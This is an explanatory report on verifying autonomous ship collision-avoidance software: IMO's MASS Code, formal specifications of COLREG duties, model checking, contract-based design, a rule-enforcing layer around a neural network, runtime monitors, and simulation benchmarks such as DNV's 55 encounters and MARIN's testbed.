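The repository's contents will matter more than how the stages are divided. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, warns of false confidence if the evidence comes mainly from narrow, promotional trials under tightly controlled conditions. Shahbakhsh proposes that reports also include near misses, unsafe states and failed transfers of control, and that they record whether the ship was in open water, a channel or a port. Companies have little commercial reason to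 volunteer their near misses, so they may leave them out unless the December session makes such fields a standard part of the template. The lessons may also arrive too late to inform the mandatory Code, which, as DNV points out, IMO can adopt before the experience-building phase is complete.

IMO is addressing cybersecurity separately and has started work on a Maritime Cyber Code. Lloyd's Register's *Significant outcomes from FAL 50* describes the code as goal-based and non-mandatory, with completion expected by 2028. IMO's Facilitation Committee, which deals with port formalities and data exchange between ship and shore, leads the work with support from the Maritime Safety Committee. According to DNV's *IMO’s Facilitation Committee (FAL 50)* (2026), the proposed code is to cover ships, port facilities and the interface between them. A joint expert group is planned for 2027.

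New radio equipment may eventually protect better against false traffic data. In May the Maritime Safety Committee also adopted rules that let ships carry the VHF data exchange system (VDES) instead of AIS from 1 January 2028. IMO describes VDES as a more advanced version of AIS that adds authentication to reduce the risk of spoofing. But VDES is voluntary, so autonomous ships will still meet vessels whose broadcasts they cannot authenticate.

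## Formal specification and mathematical proof

Once a developer and a flag state have agreed on a passing distance, a formal specification replaces a phrase such as "pass at a safe distance" with a formula that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any given voyage. Engineers can then try to prove that the software satisfies the formula in every case, which no number of test runs can show. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, reserve the word "verification" for such proofs and call the evaluation of selected cases "testing". IMO uses "verification" for both. Several other industries already use mathematical methods to assure safety-critical systems, but the maritime industry has no tradition of doing so, according to the thesis *Formal approaches to design and verification of safe control systems*.

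### A distance requirement with a score

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the distance between two ships. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a limit. Besides "not", "and" and "or", it has operators for time. G ("always") means that a statement holds at every moment, F ("eventually") that it holds at least once within a stated window, and U ("until") that one statement holds until another becomes true. With d(t) as the distance in nautical miles at time t, the requirement "always at least 0.5 nautical miles apart" becomes

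G (d(t) ≥ 0.5)

The logic also gives every voyage a score for how narrowly it met or missed the requirement. For a single comparison, the score is the quantity minus the limit. "Always" takes the lowest value over the whole voyage, so here

score = min d(t) − 0.5

In the earlier crossing encounter, own ship passes the target at 0.7 miles if it turns 60 degrees to starboard five minutes before the collision. The score is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so it meets the requirement with 0.2 miles to spare. If own ship holds its course, the ships collide, the smallest distance is zero and the score is −0.5. Turning ten minutes before the collision would give a score of 0.9. Because the score distinguishes a narrow pass from a comfortable one, developers can also use it to guide an automated search for failures.

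Researchers call this score "robustness", but it measures the margin in one run, not resistance to faults. The score also depends on the position data used to calculate it. With the false GNSS position from the earlier example, own ship's computer predicts a passing distance of 0.7 miles and calculates a score of 0.2, although the encounter ends in a collision. A tester who knows the true positions would calculate −0.5.

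*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard rules for scoring longer formulas. "Not" reverses the sign of a score, "or" takes the higher of two scores, and "eventually" takes the highest score in its window, so "and" takes the lower of two scores. Taking the lower score is awkward when one part of a formula is in miles and another in degrees, because the units then affect which score is lower. Whoever writes the formula has to choose a scale for each part, and the choice affects which failures look worst.

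### A give-way duty as a formula

A duty to give way needs a condition, a deadline and an action. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, formalise the duty in a crossing roughly like this, with their time limits filled in:

G ( lasting crossing → F[0 s, 130 s] (clear turn to starboard) and F[60 s, 200 s] (no longer on a collision course) )

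In words, whenever own ship enters a crossing encounter that will last, it must make a clear turn to starboard within 130 seconds. At some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the encounter starts, the two ships must also no longer be on a collision course.

*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) defines a crossing by three conditions: the ships would collide within a set time if both kept their course and speed, the target is in a sector to starboard of own ship, and its heading points left across own ship's path. An encounter counts as lasting if these conditions would hold for the next 60 seconds with both ships on a steady course.

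COLREG supplies none of the numbers for this duty, and the other duties need invented numbers too:

| What the formula needs | Value in Krasowski and Althoff | Nearest term in COLREG |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead a collision counts as a risk | 420 seconds | "risk of collision" |
| How long an encounter must last | 60 seconds | none |
| Deadline for the turn | 130 seconds | "ample time", "early" |
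| Size of the turn | 20 degrees | "substantial" |
| Deadline for ending the collision course | 200 seconds | none |
| Margin for a head-on meeting | 5 degrees | "nearly reciprocal" |
| When a stand-on ship must act | The target could reach own ship's path within 180 seconds | So close that the give-way ship alone cannot avoid a collision (Rule 17) |

The effect of these values is clearest in the crossing encounter, which starts 15 minutes before the collision. With a horizon of 420 seconds, own ship has no duty for the first eight minutes. It then has until just under five minutes before the collision to turn. Even if it turns as soon as the duty arises, a turn of exactly 20 degrees takes it behind the target at a distance of only about a third of a mile. This turn would satisfy one formula but violate the half-mile requirement. Both formulas are defensible readings of COLREG, so a flag state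 that accepts "formally specified rules" without checking the numbers leaves much of the ship's required behaviour undecided.

Formulas can differ even between papers that share authors. Müller and colleagues, who include Krasowski and Althoff, adapted their formulas from an earlier paper by Krasowski and Althoff. But in the later version, the window for the turn opens only after the encounter has lasted for the set time.

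The arrow in the formula means "if … then", so a voyage without any crossing satisfies the formula because the condition never becomes true. A developer could therefore report a thousand passes from a thousand runs in which own ship never had to give way. Müller and colleagues score the condition and the duty separately, which shows whether a run tested the duty. A flag state should ask for the number of runs in which the condition was true.

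Some COLREG rules lose most of their content when formalised. Under COLREG, a safe speed depends on visibility, traffic and the ship's ability to manoeuvre, among other things. Krasowski and Althoff reduce this to an upper limit, which their simulated ship cannot exceed anyway, so they leave the rule out of the proof. Encounters between more than two ships are even harder to formalise, because a ship may have to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another, and COLREG does not resolve the conflict. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that nobody can formally verify such encounters until regulators resolve it.

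### Model checking a crossing

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach and looks for one that violates the requirement. If it finds one, it can usually show the steps that lead there. If it finds none, the requirement holds for the whole model.

Shokri-Manninen, Vain and Waldén (2020), in *Formal verification of COLREG-Based Navigation of maritime autonomous systems*, applied the method to a crossing under Rule 15. They treated the encounter as a game between own ship, which has to give way, and the target, which belongs to the environment. Their tool, UPPAAL STRATEGO, works with timed automata, diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. The procedure has four steps:

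1. The modellers describe what each ship can do. When own ship detects the target, it can change speed or steer for a waypoint off its route, and later return to the route.
2. They mark as lost every state in which the ships are closer than a safe distance.
3. The tool looks for a strategy for own ship that never reaches a lost state, whatever the target does within the model.
4. Among the safe strategies, the tool uses reinforcement learning to find one that consumes little fuel.

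In the very simple ship model, speed takes whole values from 0 to 10 and changes by at most two units at a time, and the ship's heading and speed determine its next position. A second version adds wind, which is either present or absent and pushes the ship off its heading. The target will most likely keep going straight, as Rule 17 requires, but it can also deviate. Shokri-Manninen and colleagues leave out sensor and transmission errors on the grounds that modern ships have redundant sensors and error correction.

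The tool found a safe strategy both with and without wind. It also found that own ship is more likely to change course than speed. This second result is weaker because it rests on 62 simulated runs without wind and 582 with wind, at 95% confidence, rather than on a search of all states. It also largely reflects the input, because the modellers had assigned higher fuel consumption to speed changes.

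The study examined one kind of encounter between two ships and proved that they would not collide. Whether own ship passes behind the target, as Rule 15 requires, depends on where the modellers put the waypoint. The tool did not check any existing navigation software. It generated a strategy that somebody would still have to program and install, and the paper describes the model as a step towards an implementation. The same three researchers moved on to several ships in *Formal Development of Multi-vessel Navigation*. *Towards Hazard Analysis Result Verification for Autonomous Ships* (2025) also uses timed automata, applying them to the results of hazard analyses because these often depend on the analysts' judgement.

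### Dividing a ship-level requirement among components

A model of a whole ship with realistic sensors and engines quickly has too many states to search. Contracts reduce the problem by splitting it into components. Each contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A proof then has to show that the components' guarantees together imply the guarantee for the ship, and that no component assumes more than another provides.

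A small example with invented figures shows how this works. A ferry must stay at least 0.5 miles from every other vessel, and three components share the task:

- The situational-awareness component guarantees each vessel's position to within 0.10 miles.
- The positioning system guarantees to keep the ferry within 0.05 miles of the position the planner commands.
- The planner guarantees that every commanded position is at least 0.65 miles from the reported position of every vessel.

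In the worst case both errors reduce the distance, so

true distance ≥ 0.65 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.50

An automated theorem prover can check this step by searching for numbers that satisfy all three contracts but violate the ship's. If the planner kept only 0.60 miles, the prover would find a case in which the true distance is 0.45 miles. This functional proof also depends on sensor accuracy, a non-functional property. If the sensor supplier could achieve no better than 0.20 miles, the planner would need a margin of 0.75 miles.

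Torben, Smogeli and colleagues (2023), in *Towards contract-based verification for autonomous vessels*, developed a method of this kind around the theorem prover Z3 and demonstrated it on an autonomous passenger ferry. They start from the hazards in the ferry's interaction with its surroundings, derive a contract for the whole vessel, and refine it step by step into contracts for components. They then test each component against its contract in simulation and combine the results to verify the whole system. The proof therefore covers how the vessel's contract is divided among the components, while the evidence that each component meets its contract comes from tests.

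Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, worked out the contracts for such a ferry in more detail. The ferry follows a fixed path and avoids collisions by adjusting its speed, so its contract contains no turn to starboard. The planner assumes four things:

- Someone has configured a valid route and a safe minimum distance.
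- The data on other vessels are accurate enough.
- The data on the ferry itself are accurate enough.
- The positioning system carries out commands accurately enough.

"Enough" means an agreed minimum accuracy that has no figure yet. The assumptions about other vessels are equally general and refer to the behaviour relevant to the location. So far the study provides more a structure for evidence than evidence itself. It reports no simulated encounters and lists as open research how to derive the test scope, pass criteria and simulator requirements from a contract.

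Sitorus and colleagues point out that verifying components provides little assurance about the complete system, because failures can arise from the interaction of parts that each work correctly. Contracts are meant to address this by specifying the interactions, but they include only those that someone has thought of. Glomsrud and colleagues use a systematic hazard analysis to find interactions that could cause failures. For example, they consider what happens if the planner sends no command, or orders a speed that is too high or too low. This makes omissions less likely but does not rule them out.

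Contracts also help when software changes, a problem that the MASS Code leaves largely to the developer and the flag state. If a new version of one component still meets its old contract, the proof for the rest of the ship remains valid and only that component needs new tests. *Continuous Contract Based Verification of Updates in Maritime Shipboard Equipment* (2021) pursues this idea for equipment already in service. A retrained network that turns two minutes later than before would violate its contract only if the contract included a deadline.

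### A verified layer around a neural network

Krasowski and Althoff took a different route for software that learns. They did not try to prove anything about their neural network. Instead, they put a layer around it that works out which actions comply with the formalised rules, and the network can choose only among these. The layer does its work in three steps:

1. It determines which duty applies. Own ship may be free to manoeuvre, may have to stand on or give way, or may be in an emergency.
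2. It works out the permitted actions. A free ship may take any normal action, and a stand-on ship may only keep its course and speed. For a give-way ship, the layer searches for manoeuvres that begin with a sufficiently large turn and end with the ships no longer on a collision course.
3. It blocks all other actions. In an emergency it takes the choice away from the network altogether and hands over to a fixed controller.

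The proof shows that this procedure represents the formalised rules and their order of priority. It assumes that two power-driven ships meet on the open sea, with no obstacles or traffic lanes nearby, and that no duty applies at the start. It also assumes that own ship, a 175-metre container ship, knows the target's position, course and speed without error, and that the software sets own ship's acceleration and rate of turn directly, without wind, current or rudder delay. When own ship gives way, the layer assumes that the target holds its course and speed. To detect an emergency, it allows for any target movement within set limits of speed and acceleration.

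Krasowski and Althoff created 2,000 critical encounters, trained the networks on 70% of them and tested them on the rest. They also took 49 encounters from AIS recordings made off the US coast in January 2019 and replaced one ship in each with own ship. For every variant, they trained ten networks and averaged the results.

| Encounters and variant | Reached goal | Collided | Rule violations per run |
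|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed, reward for following rules, no layer | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Constructed, same networks, layer added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Constructed, layer used from the start of training | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Recorded, reward for following rules, no layer | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| Recorded, same networks, layer added after training | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Recorded, layer used from the start of training | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |

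The zeros in the last column confirm that the program works as designed, but they are not independent evidence of good seamanship, because the layer uses the same formulas as the count of violations. The collision counts are more informative. On the constructed encounters, the networks without the layer collided in roughly one run in 35, and the networks with it never collided. On the recorded encounters, the difference is much smaller than it looks, because 0.41% of 490 runs is two collisions.

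The results also show that rewarding a network for following the rules does not make it follow them reliably. Adding the layer to a trained network almost halved its success rate on the constructed encounters, probably because the layer steered the ship into situations that were rare in its training. The difference on recorded traffic was small, but this is still a serious practical problem for a developer who wants to retrofit such a layer to a product.

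The approach helps with certification because the proof does not depend on what the network has learned, so a developer can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Verifying the network itself would require showing, after each retraining, that it gives an acceptable output for every possible combination of its 27 inputs and that a whole sequence of such outputs leads to a compliant manoeuvre. However, the layer guarantees only what its formulas specify, and a ship can comply with all of them while travelling too slowly, taking long detours or never arriving.

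### What a proof covers

A proof covers every case in the model, including combinations of position and speed that no tester would think of. It can also expose mistakes in the requirements themselves. Krasowski and Althoff prove, for instance, that no more than one type of encounter can apply to own ship at a time, so the software never has to obey two contradictory duties towards the same target. A complete set of rules would also need at least one type to apply whenever the ships are on a collision course. Their proof does not establish this, and if no type applied, own ship would have no duty to act.

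Krasowski and Althoff also do not prove that a compliant manoeuvre always exists. They tuned the time limits by hand so that the ship detects an encounter early enough to deal with it, and they leave a proof that the limits always suffice to future work. There is even less to prove in an emergency, because COLREG does not define how to minimise the risk of collision. The emergency controller was active for about 6% of the time in the constructed encounters. It avoided every collision in testing, but there is no proof that it always will.

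The most basic limitation is that the model may be wrong. Leahy and colleagues note that engineers often cannot verify a complex system directly, so they verify a model of it instead. Much can depend on a single parameter, such as the limit on a target's acceleration. Krasowski and Althoff assume that a target accelerates by at most 0.045 metres per second squared in any direction, which allows a ship at 6 metres per second (about 12 knots) to turn some 26 degrees a minute. But their own ship, at the same speed and its maximum rate of turn, has a sideways acceleration of 0.18 metres per second squared, four times the limit. A target as agile as own ship could therefore leave the area in which the layer expects it to stay. A fishing boat could easily turn that fast, though a large, heavily laden ship may never do so. The developer would have to set the limit for the most agile vessel in the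 operating area, and the software would then declare emergencies more often.

If the software misperceives a target, ships can collide without violating any formula in the proof. In the example with the false GNSS position, the software calculates that the ships will pass at a comfortable distance, so the condition "crossing" is false and the layer permits every normal action, including holding course. The ships then collide. Shokri-Manninen and colleagues would argue that redundant sensors prevent this, which is reasonable for a single broken sensor but less convincing for GNSS jamming, which can disturb several sources at once.

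Finally, the target may break the rules. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which violations of COLREG were the largest contributing factor. Proofs that assume a compliant target cover the encounters that are least likely to end in a collision. For example, a proof that own ship gives way correctly to a target on a steady course does not apply when that target suddenly turns to port.

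### Checking the assumptions at sea

The usual reply is that a ship can check the assumptions while it sails. A runtime monitor is a program that compares incoming data with a stated condition and raises an alarm when the condition no longer holds. The assumptions above would translate into checks such as these:

| Assumption | Possible check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only one other ship matters | Count the ships on a collision course | A vessel that no sensor detects |
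| The target holds its course and speed | Compare its track with the prediction | A turn that has not started yet |
| The target's position is accurate | Compare radar with AIS | A target that only one of them reports |
| Own ship moves as in the model | Compare its response to commands with the prediction | A weakness that appears only in a hard turn |
| The ship is in open water | Compare its position with the chart | A false GNSS position |

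In the GNSS example, the comparison of radar with AIS would have turned a silent error into an alarm, possibly early enough to turn.

An alarm does not determine how the ship should respond, however. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect the change but cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid certain conditions or stop altogether. The response needs its own specification and verification. Krasowski and Althoff's layer contains both parts, since its emergency check is in effect a monitor for targets that come too close, and its emergency controller provides the response. The check has a formal definition, but only test results support the controller.

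The sailing model by Krasowski and colleagues monitors which rule applies and generates a path that will most likely comply, but it does not guarantee compliance. This takes less computing power than guaranteeing compliance and does not require a model of how other vessels move. The model omits the emergency rule because no ship needs it if every ship complies. There were no collisions in simulated traffic where all ships used the model. An autonomous ship at sea would still need the emergency rule because other ships might not comply.

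How often the monitors raise an alarm matters as much as whether they work. A proof that assumes a single target ship in open water stops applying whenever a third ship joins the encounter, and in a busy strait a third ship could be present most of the time. Under the MASS Code, the ship would then have to continue in a degraded state or enter a fallback state, depending on its operational envelope. A developer who presents a proof to a flag state should therefore also report how much of a typical voyage meets the proof's assumptions, based on traffic data for the intended route.

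## Simulation against fixed sets of encounters

The proofs in the previous section cover one target ship in open water. In a simulator, a developer can add more ships, wind and a realistic hull, and can test software whose source code stays secret. But each run covers only one encounter, so the value of the evidence depends on which encounters the tester chooses and how many.

For a long time, researchers tested navigation algorithms on very few encounters. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 papers from 2010 to 2020 that proposed navigation algorithms for ships. In 86 of them, the researchers tested the algorithm in simulation on 1 to 12 scenarios, often designed by hand. Three papers used a real or model boat, and the other 43 contained no verification or validation. Only 48% of the papers aimed to comply with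 COLREG. Larger standard sets of encounters have appeared since, and the best known comes from the classification society DNV.

### How a test bench works

Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, who all work at DNV, propose a layout that is fairly typical. A run goes through these steps:

1. A test manager loads an encounter, which consists of the starting position, course and speed of every ship.
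2. The simulator sends the navigation software the data it would have at sea, usually a list of target ships with their positions, courses and speeds.
3. The software returns a new course, speed or rudder angle.
4. A ship-motion model calculates how own ship responds, and the simulator moves the target ships as well.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the ships are clear of each other. An evaluator then scores the recorded tracks.

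Engineers call this arrangement "in the loop" because each of the software's decisions changes the input it receives next. Testing this way can therefore reveal that a program turns correctly but then turns back too early, an error that a test of single inputs and outputs would miss.

The simplest ship-motion model treats the ship as a point that changes course instantly, as in the crossing example. Better models calculate the forces from the hull, propeller and rudder, and use them to work out the ship's forward, sideways and turning motion. A simulated tanker then takes time to start turning and loses speed in the turn, like a real one.

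Target ships can follow fixed tracks or be steered by collision-avoidance software, which Pedersen and colleagues allow to obey COLREG fully, partly or not at all. The choice can change what own ship has to do to pass the test. When own ship is the stand-on ship, it can pass by keeping its course and speed if the target gives way, but if the target does not, own ship has to judge when to act under Rule 17. A test report that lists only the starting positions doesn't show how the targets behaved.

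Two common shortcuts also limit what a run shows. Many test benches give the software a perfect list of targets, so the result applies to the decision module and not to the cameras, radar or sensor fusion. *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025) uses a traffic simulator to study how collision avoidance depends on the quality of that list. The other shortcut is to stop the simulator's clock while the software computes, which hides the effect of slow computation. In the crossing example, every minute of delay reduces own ship's passing distance by 0.14 miles, so the clock has to keep running in any test of timing.

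### Connecting closed models from several suppliers

A realistic simulation may need an engine model from one company, a steering model from another and navigation software from a third, none of which wants to share its source code. Co-simulation lets these programs run together without it. Each supplier exports a compiled model with a description of its inputs and outputs, most often in the format of an open standard called the Functional Mock-up Interface. A coordinating program gives each model its inputs, advances it by a short time step, such as a tenth of a second, and passes its outputs to the models that need them.

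Between exchanges, each model uses slightly old values from the others. In a chain from autopilot to steering gear to hull and back, every link can add one time step of delay. With four links and a step of one second, the autopilot may react to a heading four seconds old. This hardly affects the passing distance, but it can make the simulated ship weave when the real one would not. The usual check is to halve the step and see whether the tracks stay the same.

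Closed models that work correctly on their own can also produce wrong results when connected, for example when one sends a speed in knots and the next interprets the value as metres per second. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024) therefore recommend checking each model separately and then checking the connected models together.

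DNV's *maritime-schema* defines open file formats for test data, covering the starting situation, the collision-avoidance system's output and the resulting ship motion. Two developers who use it can run the same encounter, and a tester can compare their systems' outputs directly.

### Where the encounters come from

Experts wrote the oldest lists of test encounters. In 1987 the Japanese researcher Imazu proposed 22 situations with one, two or three target ships, and developers still use them. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) uses Imazu encounters to demonstrate a planner that avoids shallow water as well as other ships. Bonser of the Australian Maritime College proposes a newer list, the AMC Test, as a standard. It has 80 simulator scenarios, grouped into open sea, restricted visibility,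 coastal waters and complex navigation.

Pedersen and colleagues have two objections to the Imazu set. Its positions, courses and speeds are fixed, although a small change in any of them can completely change how the software behaves. In encounters with several targets, all of them would hit own ship at the same place and time, which is unlikely at sea.

Recorded AIS traffic gives a more realistic mix of encounters. The tester searches the recordings for ships that came close to each other, replaces one of them with the ship under test and replays the rest, as Krasowski and Althoff did with 49 encounters off the US coast. *Developing robust traffic navigation scenarios for autonomous ship testing*, by Xin, Liu and colleagues, combines extracting such scenarios with sampling for complex waters.

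Replays are limited because the recorded ships do not react to own ship. If the ship that the tester removed had given way in good time, so that the target held its course, the target will do the same in the replay even if own ship behaves quite differently. AIS recordings also leave out boats without a transmitter and mostly show encounters that ended well.

Systematic variation covers encounters that fall between recorded cases. The tester picks a type of encounter and changes the bearing, the speeds and the time to collision in small steps. With 36 bearings, 10 speed ratios and 10 times to collision, one target ship gives 3,600 encounters and two give about 13 million. At ten seconds per run, a single computer would need four years for the second set, so testers sample the combinations or use an optimisation program to search for the difficult ones, which is the subject of the next section.

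### DNV's 55 situations

Pedersen and colleagues chose their standard set on the basis of historical traffic situations, interviews with experienced navigators and an analysis of how the COLREG rules interact. It is built from five types of encounter. The single-target situations are these:

| Type | Bearing of target from own ship's bow | Target's speed divided by own ship's | Minutes to collision |
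|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 2° | 1.2 | 15 |
| Crossing, own ship gives way | 20° | 0.8 | 12 |
| Crossing, own ship stands on | 330° | 0.6 | 17 |
| Own ship overtakes | 15° | 0.5 | 14 |
| Target overtakes own ship | 195° | 1.6 | 19 |

The other situations combine these types. If a type may occur more than once, five types give 15 pairs and 35 groups of three, which together with the five single types makes 55. So the set contains every combination of one, two or three targets, each with one particular geometry.

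The tester constructs an encounter by working backwards from the collision. DNV's *Input files* page has a head-on example with own ship at 10 knots and the values in the first row of the table. In 15 minutes own ship covers 2.5 miles and the target, at 12 knots, covers 3 miles, so the target must start about 5.5 miles away. Its course is within four degrees of exactly opposite. When there are several targets, each has its own time to collision, so they do not all collide with own ship at the same moment, as they would in the Imazu set.

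The set covers Rules 2, 8 and 13 to 17 for power-driven ships in sight of one another. It does not cover fog, narrow channels, traffic lanes or the special duties towards fishing and sailing vessels. Every target starts on an exact collision course, so the software never has to decide whether a ship that will pass at, for example, 0.4 miles is a risk. Treating every vessel as a threat would not worsen a program's results on this set, but it would make the ship turn constantly in a busy strait.

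Situations with several targets are harder to assess because own ship's duties can conflict. In 6 of the 15 pairs, own ship has to keep clear of one ship and hold its course and speed for the other. If the groups of three follow the same pattern, 21 of those 35 contain the same conflict, bringing the total to 27 of the benchmark's 55 situations. COLREG does not resolve such conflicts, and Pedersen and colleagues assign them to Rule 2, the general duty of good seamanship. These situations therefore have no agreed correct answer, and somebody has to judge what counts as a pass.

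DNV presents the set as a quick "pre-screening" of basic functions. If the software fails any situation, the developer corrects it and starts again. If it passes them all, the developer moves on to DNV's free Ship Traffic Generator, which produces any number of variants within ranges the user sets and can add shallow areas.

### Turning a track into a score

The DNV layout includes a "COLREG evaluator", but Pedersen and colleagues give no formula or pass mark for it, so the standard set of 55 situations has no standard scoring method. Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues had earlier proposed ways to score COLREG compliance numerically, as a kind of road test for autonomous vessels.

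From a recorded track, an evaluator can measure the smallest distance between the ships, the time of the first manoeuvre, the size and direction of the turn, and whether own ship crossed ahead of the target. It then compares these with limits. In the crossing example, own ship turns 60 degrees to starboard five minutes before the ships would have collided, and passes at 0.7 miles. Suppose a tester awards 100 points for a mile or more, none for 0.2 miles or less, and a proportional number in between. The distance then earns 63 points. The direction and size of the turn earn 100 each. If the tester wants action at least ten minutes ahead, the timing earns nothing. The average is 66, but a different tester could defend 90 or 40 for the same track.

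Averages over a whole set can be misleading. A system that handles 54 of 55 situations perfectly and collides in the other averages 98 out of 100. A useful report gives the number of collisions and rule violations and the worst result alongside the average.

Conflicting duties make automatic scoring harder still. Pedersen and colleagues classify each pair of ships separately. An evaluator that also scores each pair separately will penalise own ship for turning away from one vessel when it should hold course for another, even if any experienced officer would have turned. The tester needs an expert's judgement or a rule about which duty prevails in these situations, and should write it down before the test.

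### MARIN's Autonomy Testbed

The Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN) has been working on the missing scoring method for several years. Its *New Joint Industry Project for Collision Avoided Testbed* (2020) invited classification societies, developers and ship operators to develop a standard method together, with a large set of traffic scenarios and a way to quantify performance.

MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept testbed for unmanned surface vehicles (USVs). Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency and COMMIT, the Dutch defence organisation for equipment and IT, commissioned the work, which took a year and a half. The scenarios come from experienced seafarers and from AIS data for two sea areas. The testbed scores safe navigation, COLREG compliance and operational performance separately, so a ship that avoids every collision by stopping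 would score well on the first and badly on the last. MARIN scored two collision-avoidance systems and examined whether the scores were specific and explainable enough, but the page does not give the scores. A follow-up project aims to develop a framework for certification bodies.

According to MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026), MARIN used the testbed in October 2026 to run Robosys Automation's commercial Voyager AI software against the 55 DNV situations. The tests also included dense traffic from AIS recordings, fishing vessels, waters close to shore and randomly generated encounters, which cover some of what the 55 leave out.

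MarineLink reports that MARIN obtained performance scores, but the article gives none, and there is no sign that either party has published them elsewhere. The announcement establishes that the tests took place, but an outsider cannot tell how many of the 55 situations the software passed, what distance counted as safe, how the target ships behaved or how the scorers treated conflicting duties. The headline says that Robosys "validates" its software, whereas the article describes a testbed that will be able to validate such systems once it is mature.

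The article also calls the evaluation independent, which is partly fair because Robosys did not write the 55 situations or run the simulator. But the company and MARIN have worked together since 2018. Unmanned Systems Technology (2023) reports that MARIN used an earlier Robosys product, Voyager 100, as the reference software for comparing other systems and, from 2020, as the benchmark for developing a testbed. Flaherty's *AI boosts collision tests* describes how MARIN later combined its own simulation software with Voyager AI. This does not mean that the scores are biased, but a test method developed around one company's product may suit that product. A flag state would want to see the criteria and the other system's results before relying on the method.

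### What 55 passes would prove

Suppose a system did pass all 55. If the encounters were a random sample, simple statistics would give an upper bound on the failure rate. Let p be the share of encounters in which the software fails. The probability that it passes n random encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

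(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The exact values are close to this rule except when n is small:

| Random encounters, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The first row, 55, is the largest number of scenarios that Porres and colleagues found in the older simulation studies. A ship that has twenty encounters a week and fails in 5% of them gets an average of one a week wrong. With one failure among the 55 scenarios, the bound rises to about 8%.

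Even the 5% does not apply to the DNV set, because the set is not a random sample but contains one example of each combination, regardless of how often it occurs at sea. Running the set a hundred times adds no information if the software always reacts the same way. Developers can also correct their software and repeat the test, so any developer who persists will eventually report 55 out of 55. Such a result shows that the software handles these 55 cases, which is the purpose of a pre-screening.

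The calculation does work for encounters that a generator draws at random, but the bound then applies only to the range of encounters from which the generator draws. For example, Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to steer a simulated 1:70 scale model of a supply ship. They tested it in head-on meetings, crossings from starboard and crossings from port, and it behaved correctly in all 100 episodes of each type.

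If the variations were random, 100 passes bound the failure rate for each type at 3%. That bound applies only to a narrow range of conditions, because Larsen and colleagues varied the angles by no more than five degrees either way, with one target and a calm sea without wind or current. They warned that the results did not guarantee the same behaviour in more complex scenarios. They also ran the network in traffic from AIS recordings in the Trondheim Fjord area, where they did not expect it always to find a solution that complied with COLREG. For those runs, they showed plotted tracks instead of a success rate.

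Lowering the bound on the failure rate from 5% to 0.1% takes 3,000 random encounters without a failure, which is easy on a computer. Justifying the distribution they are drawn from is harder. A year of AIS data may be a reasonable basis for a ferry on one route, but no single distribution is adequate for a ship that trades worldwide, and the developer would have to report a separate bound for each type of water.

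### Test data that the manufacturer has not seen

DNV's 55 situations are public, so a developer can tune software to them or even train it on them. In the German VerifAI framework of Stach and colleagues, the auditor avoids this problem by testing each component with data that the manufacturer did not use in development. The framework has one guideline for manufacturers and another for the auditing authority, which works in three stages.

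In the **preliminary audit**, the authority decides whether the manufacturer's paperwork is complete enough for a test. The paperwork includes component descriptions and the manufacturer's proposed metrics and success criteria.

In the main audit, the authority records real data, modifies existing data or generates artificial data for the test. Manufacturers must name any public datasets they used, so that the authority can avoid testing on them. If the system passes, the authority defines which events will require another audit, such as a software update or a change in operating conditions.

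The **re-audit** can be limited to the components that changed.

Under these rules, an auditor could not use the 55 situations for any product whose developer had trained on them, but could draw new encounters from the same generator and keep them secret until the test. However, outsiders could not repeat a secret test, and each failure the auditor explained to the manufacturer would reveal part of the hidden set. The manufacturer also proposes the success criteria, so an authority without its own view of a safe passing distance might accept a lenient one. VerifAI is still a concept, and Stach and colleagues do not report an audit of a real product.

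### When a simulator deserves trust

All of these results depend on whether the simulated ship moves like the real one. The MASS Code does not let simulation replace full-scale tests, and one good use of those tests is to check the simulator. Shipyards already collect the necessary data during sea trials. In a turning-circle test, the crew puts the rudder hard over and records how far the ship travels ahead and sideways. In a zig-zag test, they swing the rudder from side to side and record how far the heading overshoots. A tester can run the same manoeuvres in the simulator and compare the results.

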